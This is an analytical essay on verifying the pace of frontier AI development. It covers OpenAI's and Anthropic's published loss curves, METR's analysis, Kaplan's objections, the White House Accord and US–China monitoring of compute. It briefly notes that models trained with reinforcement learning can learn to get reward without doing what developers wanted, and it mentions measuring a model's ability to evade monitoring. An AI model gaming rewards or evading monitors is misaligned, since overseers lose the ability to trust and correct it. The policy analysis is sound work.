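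OpenAI wanted the figures to support what Pachocki called common limits. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each company would commit not to cross a given limit, based on loss and other measurements, until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour well enough. It could then go on to the next limit. This resembles Axelrod's advice to divide a treaty into stages.

### What pretraining loss measures

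Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as science problems or programming, and the developer's software rewards it for good results. Pretraining loss depends only on the first stage.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate log-perplexity with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". If that was 40%, the loss for this word is −ln(0.40), or about 0.92. The log-perplexity is the average loss over every token (a word or a piece of one) in a text that the model has not seen. A lower figure means better prediction.

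OpenAI's text was a fixed sample of its own code. The values in the table come from Pachocki's post, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts them into the probability that a model typically gave the correct next token.

| Point on OpenAI's scale | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
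| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

The steps look small, but they have accompanied large changes in what the models can do. Nobody knew beforehand which ability would appear at which value, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky noted when the chart came out. That makes it hard to choose a limit in advance.

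Loss still has advantages over the alternatives. Ordinary tests stop being useful once models answer nearly everything correctly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Loss has remained much more useful as a measure, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). It may also be a better basis for a limit than training compute because developers keep learning to get more from the same amount of computing, as a METR employee, speaking personally, argued in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

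### The faster fall since February 2026

METR analysed OpenAI's figures two days after they appeared. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out OpenAI's internal model, and found that the lines met in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take OpenAI almost seven years at the old rate and about one year at the new rate.

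The exact multiple depends on the method. METR later gave a range of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. Two indices that combine many capability tests, one from the research group Epoch AI and one from METR, show no similar break in early 2026, so the multiple does not mean that the models became useful seven times as fast.

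Three METR researchers suggested a reason for this mismatch on 5 December, in a note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. A model's test results depend both on how well it predicts text and on how well it uses extra output, such as long reasoning before an answer. For some years OpenAI may have mainly improved its models' use of extra output, and then mainly their prediction of text. The indices would then have risen steadily while the loss stayed almost flat and later dropped.

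*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation for the drop. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research bearing fruit at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied its accumulated improvements, and then used computing power it already had to train larger models in quick succession. gw thinks METR should have included this explanation and treated it as the default.

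OpenAI's chart gives gw some support. GPT-5.2, from late 2025, scored about the same as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, and the later GPT-5.5 only about matched GPT-4.5, so part of the 2026 fall only returned OpenAI's loss to a level it had already reached. But catching up may not explain everything, because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat, and METR thinks it also fell faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's.

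Some of the pattern could also come from the measurement. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact, and OpenAI admitted that its sample of unseen text was small. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's suspicion but adds that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. For example, a passage with a total loss of 200 averages 0.80 per token when divided into 250 tokens, but 0.89 when divided into 225 longer ones, even if the model predicts the passage equally well. An uncorrected change like this after GPT-4 would make the flat years look flatter than they were.

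Like METR, Raschka wanted more data than OpenAI had given. He asked for the same chart plotted against training compute, which would best distinguish a one-off recovery from a lasting acceleration. If the recent models used far more compute than the earlier ones, gw's account would look stronger. If they used about the same amount, OpenAI must have found much better methods, and a rival would have more reason to worry that AI was already speeding up the research.

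### Kaplan's objections to a limit on loss

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, for example for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He has three objections to using it as a limit. The most important is that it doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The figures below are his, as given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article. Anthropic calls the capability index AECI.

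| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI had trained o1 and o3 to reason through a problem before answering. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though their losses differed by only 0.002. GPT-4.5, a larger model without that training, scored 12 points lower than o3, even though its loss was lower by more than a year's progress at the old rate. Anthropic saw the same pattern in Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly equal losses but index values of 130, 133 and 140.

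A developer can also change the number by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. Under a limit, a developer would be tempted to make its model look worse than it is. OpenAI tests on computer code, so a company in its position could, for example, leave some code out of pretraining and teach it later, in the stage that loss does not cover.

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous kind of training. A model rewarded for results can learn to get the reward without doing what its developers wanted. Researchers are still working out how this happens. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a method for measuring which training pressures make bad traits more common. Lorica adds, from his reading of Kaplan,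 that companies could spend the wait finding better training methods and might then advance very quickly once the limit was lifted.

These are strong objections to limits based on loss alone, but Kaplan himself reports that Pachocki had proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements". Kaplan's examples also come from 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI's pretraining had stalled and reinforcement learning supplied most of the gains. In 2026, by contrast, loss fell sharply while the capability indices stayed on trend. A rival watching only loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models and then, about a year later, might have overestimated how suddenly OpenAI was advancing. Loss can therefore produce both missed violations and false alarms, as those terms are used in the worked example.

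Kaplan would combine measures of a model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also said Anthropic would share data with OpenAI and others. Kaplan's measures at least partly answer Mowshowitz, who had complained a few days earlier that Anthropic preferred capability tests but had not named a concrete one.

### The curves as signals of restraint

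No common limit was in force when the companies published their curves, so the curves could not show that anyone was complying with one. OpenAI's curve shows the company moving much faster than before rather than holding back, and Pachocki wrote that a similar avalanche of pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027. Publication may also have helped competitors decide where to invest. Raschka took the chart as confirmation that pretraining still produces gains, and a laboratory that had doubted this might now invest more in it.

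Even with a limit in force, a curve would be weak evidence that a company was complying, because each company measures itself. Suppose the limit were 0.70 and a rival saw a 20% chance that OpenAI had secretly passed it. A cheating company could publish an accurate curve and simply omit the offending model. If it always managed to do so, a clean curve would leave the rival's suspicion at 20%. If an outside inspector with good access exposed such omissions 60% of the time, and never accused an honest company, a clean curve would reduce the suspicion to

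0.20 × 0.40 / (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80) ≈ 9%.

Most of the reassurance therefore comes from the inspector. Employees provide some too, since many know which models exist and, as Axios found in November, many will talk to a journalist. Inventing figures would be riskier for a company than leaving one out.

Publishing a curve also reveals nothing about how to build a model, so a company can disclose its pace and still keep its methods secret. This helps an agreement, because openness then does the company less harm. But the curves therefore don't contradict the earlier evidence of secrecy about data, compute and methods, although Kaplan did give some information about Anthropic's training compute.

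Anthropic and OpenAI each tested on their own code, so only the slopes of the two curves can be compared. Each company can see roughly how the other's pace is changing, but not who is ahead. This is an advantage in one respect, because in the race models, two sides that discover they are almost level may cut safety sharply. But using separate tests is a serious defect for a common limit, because 0.70 might be easy to reach on one company's code and very hard on the other's. To set such a limit, the companies would need to agree on a test text, keep it out of everyone's training data, and correct for differences in how their models split text into tokens. An outside body could hold the text.

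### Was Anthropic's answer reciprocity?

Kaplan's phrase "responding in kind" suggests that one company's publication prompted the other's, and the timing fits, since the two appeared within two weeks of each other. Joliot's publication in 1939, by contrast, ended an attempt at shared secrecy.

But Anthropic had other reasons to answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had called on companies to publish the scores of their best internal systems, thanked OpenAI publicly and added "More than Anthropic did!" Mowshowitz urged Anthropic and Google to do the same, and Ajeya Cotra of METR hoped other companies would. Anthropic presents itself as the careful company, so it could hardly ignore this for long. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes this kind of pressure in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic tells recruits to let the companies they turned down know which responsible practice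 attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. The same pressure may have influenced Anthropic in November.

Anthropic may also have given up less by replying than it seems. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, guessed that the unredacted METR assessment contained equivalent scores for Anthropic's models, though he had no inside information. If he was right, Anthropic published in December information it had withheld in November. The most natural explanation would be that OpenAI's move changed Anthropic's incentives, because once one company has published its figures, the other loses less by matching it and looks worse if it refuses.

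The two companies exchanged only information. Neither slowed down in return for the other slowing down, and a single exchange cannot show what either would do if the other stopped. If both began to publish regularly, a missing update could also arouse false suspicion.

### Amodei's proposals and Anthropic's three measurements

Pachocki's post links to Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which appeared in early autumn 2026, so the exchange began before OpenAI published anything. The essay proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, that democratic governments and the industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

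In the second essay, from November, Amodei calls for legislation that would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a broader pace for the most advanced models. He still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears authoritarian states would get ahead. He wants developers to slow down enough to keep control.

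Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes most of Amodei's legal proposals but not the reasoning behind them. Amodei believes that a leading company can pull the others towards better practices, though he admits that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore encourages two races at once, towards superintelligence and towards safety standards that he considers far too low. Anthropic is also calling for limits while training stronger models, so a rival cannot tell from the essays whether Anthropic would slow down if others did.

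Some figures that Anthropic has published would be better evidence of a slowdown than a loss curve. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces three measures and gives a snapshot of the company's own numbers. They cover how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees what its AI agents do on its systems, and how it divides its computing power among different uses. Anthropic expects the numbers to change if companies coordinate on pacing, which makes them promising signals. A company that slowed down would shift computing power away from building stronger models almost at once, whereas its loss curve would just stop adding points, which might also happen if the company were hiding a model.

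The weak point is the definition of each use of computing power. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to limit the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. They assume that companies will relabel their work to escape the limit, so they would count doubtful cases as capability work. The safest definition would count everything an AI company does, but the limit would then leave the company no computing power for safety research, and outsiders would lose access to its models. They therefore allow exceptions for some safety and product work, which they say could be cut back if they proved too hard to judge.

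Outsiders can sometimes learn more from such figures than the company itself did. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July entry in METR's *Notes* (2026), Thomas Kwa argued that, on standard economic assumptions, this implied that coding agents alone more than doubled the output of individual researchers. His calculation gave readers a reason to ask whether Anthropic's August risk report was right to put the overall speed-up below two. The report could still be right, because faster researchers may have to wait for experiments to finish.

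### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors. It plans to give several outside organisations access to systems, data and internal processes comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators are to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the three above. METR's eleven weeks inside the company were an early version of this arrangement. OpenAI has started more cautiously. By December, Apollo Research had announced a pilot with OpenAI "towards embedded evaluations".

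Of the measures taken in late 2026, inviting an outside evaluator into a company comes closest to an inspection under an arms treaty. The evaluator can look for models that the company left out of its published progress curve. But the company can withdraw the invitation, and in METR's case it also decided what outsiders could read. Competitors learn only what the evaluator is allowed to publish. They would be better protected if the same evaluator worked inside several companies under the same rules, because it could then report that one company had exceeded a shared limit without revealing how.

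### The White House Accord and the state laws

On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord is voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes commitments on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, the parties called it "morally binding" and left room for later federal legislation. Amodei says the accord also encouraged steps similar to embedded evaluators. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, was more critical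 and summarized part of its terms as "police yourselves".

The Accord's deadlines came later. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors a month before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. The Accord could still support restraint, because it covers all the main American developers and no company has to accept outside scrutiny alone. But the auditors would have to report on the pace of development and share their findings with the other signatories.

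State laws are compulsory, but they deal mainly with accidents and safety plans. METR's *Notes* include a guide to the California, New York and Illinois laws for laboratory staff. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers, which makes it riskier for a company to publish a false curve or hide a model. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

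The California law requires large developers to send the state's emergency office summaries of how they assess the risk of catastrophe from using their models internally. Those summaries are confidential, and companies may remove trade secrets from what they publish. State officials may therefore learn of a dangerous unreleased model that neither the public nor competitors know about.

| Measure | Voluntary or compulsory | Who receives the information | Unreleased models |
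|---|---|---|---|
| Loss curves | Voluntary | Everyone, including rivals | Those the company chooses to include |
| Anthropic's three measurements | Voluntary | Everyone, including rivals | Indirectly, through figures on internal research |
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary | The evaluators, and others only as far as the company allows | Yes |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Auditors and company boards | Depends on the standards due in January 2027 |
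| State laws | Compulsory | Everyone for safety frameworks, officials for most reports | In part |

None of the compulsory rules makes a company show its rivals how fast it is advancing. Amodei's legislation might. He wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and Mowshowitz strongly agrees with him on this. Illinois has gone furthest so far with SB 315, which *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. The audits start in 2028. If OpenAI's log-perplexity keeps falling at the rate METR measured, it will have dropped by about another 0.17 by then, more than the entire drop from GPT-4 to the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics.

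## Checking a US–China limit on AI when research is secret

The White House Accord and the exchange of loss curves involved only American companies. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, each would need evidence about developers in the other country, and that evidence would be hardest to get if the developers published nothing. Each government would then depend on outside observation, espionage, and whatever the other side let inspectors see.

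### The hotline of September 2026

As of early December 2026, the United States and China had no agreed limit on AI. During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in late September, the two governments agreed to start a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

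In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would share methods for testing models and that either could alert the other directly to a serious incident, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The arrangement includes no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

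A hotline cannot verify a limit, but it could reduce the damage from a false alarm, because a government that noticed something odd could ask about it before reacting. Unlike the follow-up inquiry that made restraint last five times as long in the worked example, a hotline would not produce evidence. An honest government and a cheating one would both deny cheating, so a denial should not change how suspicious the other side is. Sir Edward Grey had the same doubt in 1909 about messages relayed by diplomats.

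A warning about an incident would be more believable than a denial, because admitting one is embarrassing. But the warning might come late, and if the incident involved an unreleased model, the rival would learn something about what that model could do.

### What outsiders could still see

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, usually close together. Daley describes such a cluster as a physical industrial installation, which needs power, cooling and fast connections between the chips. Satellites can photograph the buildings, the cooling equipment and the power lines. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so sales and customs records give a rough idea of who has them. American data centres also appear in public planning applications and company accounts, which the Chinese government can read.

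A rough calculation shows how large a training run would look from outside. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations per second. Suppose a developer achieves 40% of that rate for 100 days and each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling. Each chip then performs about 3.5 × 10^21 operations during the run.

| Size of training run (operations) | H100 chips needed for 100 days | Power |
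|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 3 | 4 kilowatts |
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 400 megawatts |

A new 40-megawatt building full of AI chips would be hard to hide from a government looking for it, but a training run of 10^26 operations in an existing data centre would be much easier. Developers have planned AI campuses that draw a gigawatt or more. A one-gigawatt campus filled with H100s would hold about 700,000 of them and could finish the run in four days, and images taken from above would show nothing unusual during that time.

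Physical signs therefore mainly show how much a rival could train rather than what it has trained. In 1909, Gerald Spicer of the Foreign Office judged Germany by its capacity. By that standard, neither the United States nor China could reassure the other today without giving up chips it uses for ordinary business.

Spies and disaffected employees could reveal some of what secrecy hides. The AI Futures Project, the group behind Kokotajlo's warning about secret AI projects, thinks it would be extremely difficult to keep AI methods from a determined state. If so, a state would also find it hard to hide a large violation. But a spy's report is hard to act on because it is private.

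### Better methods make computing power a weaker signal

A limit on training compute is based on the assumption that a dangerous model needs a large training run. Kaplan cast doubt on this in December 2026, when he published Anthropic's loss curve and wrote that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that many had taken far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. The chart also included three unreleased models, from August, September and November, which satellites would not have revealed.

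California's SB 53 counts a model as a frontier model if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations. An inspector who looked only for training runs above that threshold would have missed most of the year's Claude models.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on LessWrong, called the disclosure very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI training runs, replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions. Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have taken more. If Fable needed 3 × 10^26, he reckoned, the methods that became available in 2026 would still require about 10^26 to reproduce it. Monitoring would then still work for the most dangerous models, though with less margin than before.

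Nesov himself had overestimated how much hardware some of Anthropic's Opus models took, and he halved his estimate from the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s. Mistakes like this could produce false suspicion. If a treaty set a limit of 2 × 10^26 FLOP and a developer built an impressive model with 10^26, a rival that overestimated the compute by a factor of three would conclude that the developer had broken the treaty.

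Better methods also help a real cheater, who needs fewer chips. Suppose a secret project requires three separate groups of about 10,000 chips, and that the other side has a 60% chance per period of noticing at least one. Each group alone then has a 26% chance of discovery. If methods improve threefold, one group is enough. With the other numbers of the worked example unchanged, restraint withstands a temptation of only

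0.9 × (0.26 − 0.05) × 6.9 ≈ 1.3,

compared with 3.4 before. This is below even the temptation of 1.5 that the earlier example assumed for the period before a breakthrough looked close. Neither side has become more secretive. The same amount of secrecy simply hides more.

An inspector might mistake reinforcement learning for ordinary use, because the chips generate the model's attempts at training tasks in the same way as they generate answers for customers. The attempts also don't have to take place in one building. And as Daley points out, letting a model reason for longer can give it new abilities without any new training run.

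A developer could also divide the training run itself. Ten sites with 2,900 chips each would use about 4 megawatts apiece, which is unremarkable for a commercial data centre. The sites would have to exchange updates over slower connections, which would make training less efficient and create network traffic that somebody might notice. If the sites belonged to several companies in several countries, each company could truthfully report that its own share was below the limit. Inspectors would need a rule for adding the shares together and would have to know that the shares belonged to the same model.

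### Where AI falls among dual-use technologies

Governments have faced similar difficulties with other technologies that have both civilian and military uses. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that two properties largely determine whether a limit is practical. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. It depends on the technology's physical appearance, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they could convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors must see more when the uses are hard to distinguish, and whatever they see may reveal secrets unrelated to the treaty if the technology is highly integrated.

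They tested this on 24 weapons technologies. Some changed category over time, which gave 29 cases. The table shows one example of each combination.

| Technology | Are military uses easy to distinguish? | Range of uses | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles from the 1970s | Yes | Narrow | The superpowers agreed limits without on-site inspections at first |
| Production of nuclear material | No | Narrow | States accepted intrusive inspections |
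| Warships | Yes | Wide | States agreed limits and relied on their own intelligence |
| Space technology from the 1970s | No | Wide | Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone". Only one of the five cases they found in it produced a treaty, the ban on biological weapons, which has serious verification problems. The American space shuttle shows why such talks failed. A spacecraft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also approach one to disable it. The Soviets repeatedly asked to include the shuttle in a ban on anti-satellite weapons. The Americans refused, but had trouble devising a way to prove it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections thorough enough to settle such questions might reveal too much about other American space systems.

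They place AI in the dead zone too, and predict that efforts to control it will fail. A military AI system may look just like a civilian one from outside, and access to its inner workings could expose many other military and commercial secrets.

This prediction goes beyond their data. To keep the study to weapons, they excluded components such as microprocessors, as well as technologies that only improve other weapons, and AI as they describe it would mostly fall under those exclusions. They also consider limits on military uses, whereas a cap on training compute would apply to every large run, whatever the model's purpose. An inspector would need to distinguish a large training run from a small one, or from ordinary use. Reinforcement learning makes this harder, though not impossible.

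Different uses of a technology can also become easier to tell apart. In 1964 a proposed freeze on ballistic missiles failed partly because Soviet space rockets and military missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos and the space rockets had grown larger, so American analysts could distinguish them. The US and China could create a similar distinction in AI by requiring developers to train models in one kind of data centre and serve customers from another. High integration would still be a problem, because the training centres would hold the developers' most valuable secrets.

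Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments might do better to regulate how states use such technologies than to limit the technologies themselves. They acknowledge that governments could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done. That may be tolerable for many military uses of AI, but a response might be useless if the first use of a decisive capability had already settled the contest.

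### Daley's feedback loop

Daley considers a more modest agreement, under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it. Both could keep developing AI, but neither would be taken by surprise. He thinks such an agreement is plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to last. If a lead could become decisive, the leading country would have no reason to declare its training runs.

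He mainly argues that the usual problems of verification make one another worse in the case of AI. Suppose a developer reports only its total chip use each week. One report reveals little, but a year of them may show when the developer runs its big experiments and how often its equipment fails. A rival could combine the reports with satellite images and hiring records, and store everything until it has a better AI system to analyse it. The developer's government therefore allows inspectors less data than they ask for.

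When one government shares less data, the other is less sure that it is complying. Legislators and officials who dislike the agreement use that doubt to call for stricter proof, much as some American opponents of a test ban cited cavity decoupling. Stricter proof requires more access, which increases the fear of spying that led the first government to hold data back. Better AI can speed up each stage by helping inspectors find violations, spies draw conclusions from the same records, and developers get more from a permitted run.

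In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis lowers both the amount of openness needed to deter cheating and the amount that is safe. Whether a deal becomes easier depends on which falls faster. Daley expects the safe amount to fall faster, but he has no measurements to support this.

West Germany is an encouraging counterexample. In 1967 its officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage. But they also saw that inspections would show Moscow they were not secretly building a bomb, giving it less reason to attack them. West Germany eventually accepted the inspections. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to nuclear technology's narrow range of uses. Inspecting a reactor reveals little about a country's tanks, whereas a large AI data centre may serve commercial, military and intelligence customers in the same building.

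Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability. Inspectors would collect only what they need to judge compliance, and the inspected side could check what they had collected. The sensor for the 1987 missile treaty worked this way. An AI version might use chips that issue a cryptographic record of how much computing they have done without revealing the code. Researchers have tested ways of limiting such disclosures on six narrow tasks, but Daley says it is still conjecture whether a full system would hold up against a hostile state.

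He also wants the two countries' experts to test monitoring systems together before negotiators take fixed positions. International seismologists took two decades to do this for nuclear tests, and an AI agreement could not wait that long. Its inspectors would also have to work fast, because they could prevent little if they discovered a forbidden training run only after somebody had copied the finished model.

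### What a treaty or a threat of sabotage must observe

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose much stricter limits. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. Their treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. No one could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

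Under the assumptions used earlier, 16 H100s would need about 18 days for a training run of 10^22 operations and five years for one of 10^24. A cheater could finish the larger run in about 100 days by combining 18 clusters, each just within the limit, for about $9 million at 2025 prices. Ordinary internet connections between the clusters would slow the run, and the treaty would also require tracking where new chips go. But inspectors could not ignore small clusters just because each one was legal.

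The governments would therefore have to find nearly all the world's advanced AI chips. Scher and colleagues propose combining supply-chain records, power data, whistleblowers, intelligence work and challenge inspections. At first, inspectors would also have continuous physical access to the chips, which they would probably need to verify what the chips were doing. Tamper-resistant devices built into the chips could later replace some visits. Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information and that the United States would lose its lead.

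The treaty would also have to restrict research. If methods became three times as efficient every year, a permitted training run of 10^24 operations would match a 10^26 run using today's methods in a little over four years. Restrictions on research would slow this progress, but they are the hardest part of the treaty to verify. A team working on a better algorithm needs far fewer chips than a full training run, and a good idea fits on a few pages. Governments could lock up uranium after the Second World War, but they have no similar way to lock up a training method. Most of the evidence would have to come from informers and interviews, and much of it would be private.

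The limit could still be useful despite these difficulties. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, whereas an American–Chinese pause without wider enforcement might last a couple of years before somebody else caught up. Even a treaty that only made secret work slow and expensive could extend that time. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their plan does not yet exist.

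*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes an alternative that needs no treaty, called mutual assured AI malfunction. Each state would refrain from trying to gain overwhelming power through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, first by covert cyberattacks on its training runs and, if those failed, by physical attacks on its data centres.

The threat of sabotage relies on spies instead of inspectors. The spies would need to find out where a project was, whether it was really an attempt at dominance, how close it was to success and how to disrupt it. An inspector under Daley's agreement needs only to find an undeclared run. A saboteur also has to act before the project succeeds, so cannot easily wait for better evidence.

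| Approach | What a government must see | What it could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice of large runs | Where the chips are and how much computing they do | Runs divided between companies |
| Treaty against superintelligence | Nearly all advanced chips and much of AI research | New methods developed by small teams |
| Threatened sabotage | A project's location, purpose, progress and weak points | Hidden or widely dispersed projects |

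False alarms would also be more dangerous, because one could lead a country to attack another's data centre over a run that broke no rule, whereas in the worked example a false alarm only ended restraint. Secrecy would make such mistakes more likely. A government that feared an attack would have good reason to hide and disperse its chips, and less reason to accept inspections, because a list of sites drawn up for a treaty would be just as useful for choosing targets. The two approaches may therefore undermine each other.

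### Would full openness remove the reason to race?

The AI Futures Project's Plan A is a proposed deal in which the United States and China would jointly regulate advanced AI. It offers four options for handling information, all of which would keep a model's weights secret.

Under total research transparency, almost all code, experiments and training runs would be open to the public. Research would take place in special data centres, and all others would run only approved models. Outgoing data from the research centres would be limited to roughly a megabyte per second to make stealing weights harder, though copying a model with a trillion one-byte weights would still take only about twelve days. The project treats the limit as one layer of protection among several. The public would also receive a copy of all data leaving the research centres.

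Filtered transparency would let American and Chinese auditors work inside the research centres but publish only reports that both sides had approved. Researchers could still come and go, and would carry ideas out in their heads. Algorithmic security would prevent this by keeping the researchers and auditors on site, cut off from the outside world. The fourth option is to stop all AI research that needs a lot of computing. This would require declarations and physical inspections, but nobody would have to see the code.

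The project made very rough guesses of how much algorithmic progress would leak under the first three. The last column shows how those leaks might affect a secret project elsewhere. The calculation assumes that legal research makes training ten times as efficient, that the leaked percentage applies to the logarithm of this gain, and that the secret project would need 29,000 H100s for 100 days without the leaks.

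| Option | Share of algorithmic progress leaked | H100s a secret project would need |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 6,200 |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 9,800 |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 21,000 |

The project still prefers total transparency, mainly because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects. If research were open, outside scientists could check a company's safety claims, and governments would no longer have to rely on experts employed by the companies they regulate. Cotra (2026) supports this in *Total research transparency would be nice* by describing her experience at METR, where her team had to justify each question to the companies in advance, and for months only a few people at METR could discuss all the answers. Open research would also let anyone look for violations, including a company's competitors, who would know best what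 to look for.

Openness could also remove much of the commercial reason to race. Many researchers value being able to read a model's reasoning in ordinary language, but each company has an incentive to try designs whose reasoning people cannot read, in case a competitor does so first. No company would need to try these designs if it could see that its competitors weren't trying them. A company that tried them anyway would give up some safety for an advantage its competitors could copy immediately.

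But this argument applies to companies whose advantage lies in their methods. A government that wanted a decisive capability for itself could use the published methods in secret and publish nothing in return. Something like this happened in 1939, when open papers on fission helped to start official research in several countries. A commenter on backslashN's post also concluded from Anthropic's figures that secret projects are easier than Plan A assumes, so the pause the plan depends on could not last as long.

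Cotra also sees a political obstacle, because openness would wipe out extremely valuable company secrets and give away much of the American lead over China. She expects a more limited system based on outside auditors, although she thinks anything less than full openness would make it harder to know whether AI systems deserve trust. The Chinese government would presumably find full openness more attractive than the American government would, at least while Chinese developers were behind.

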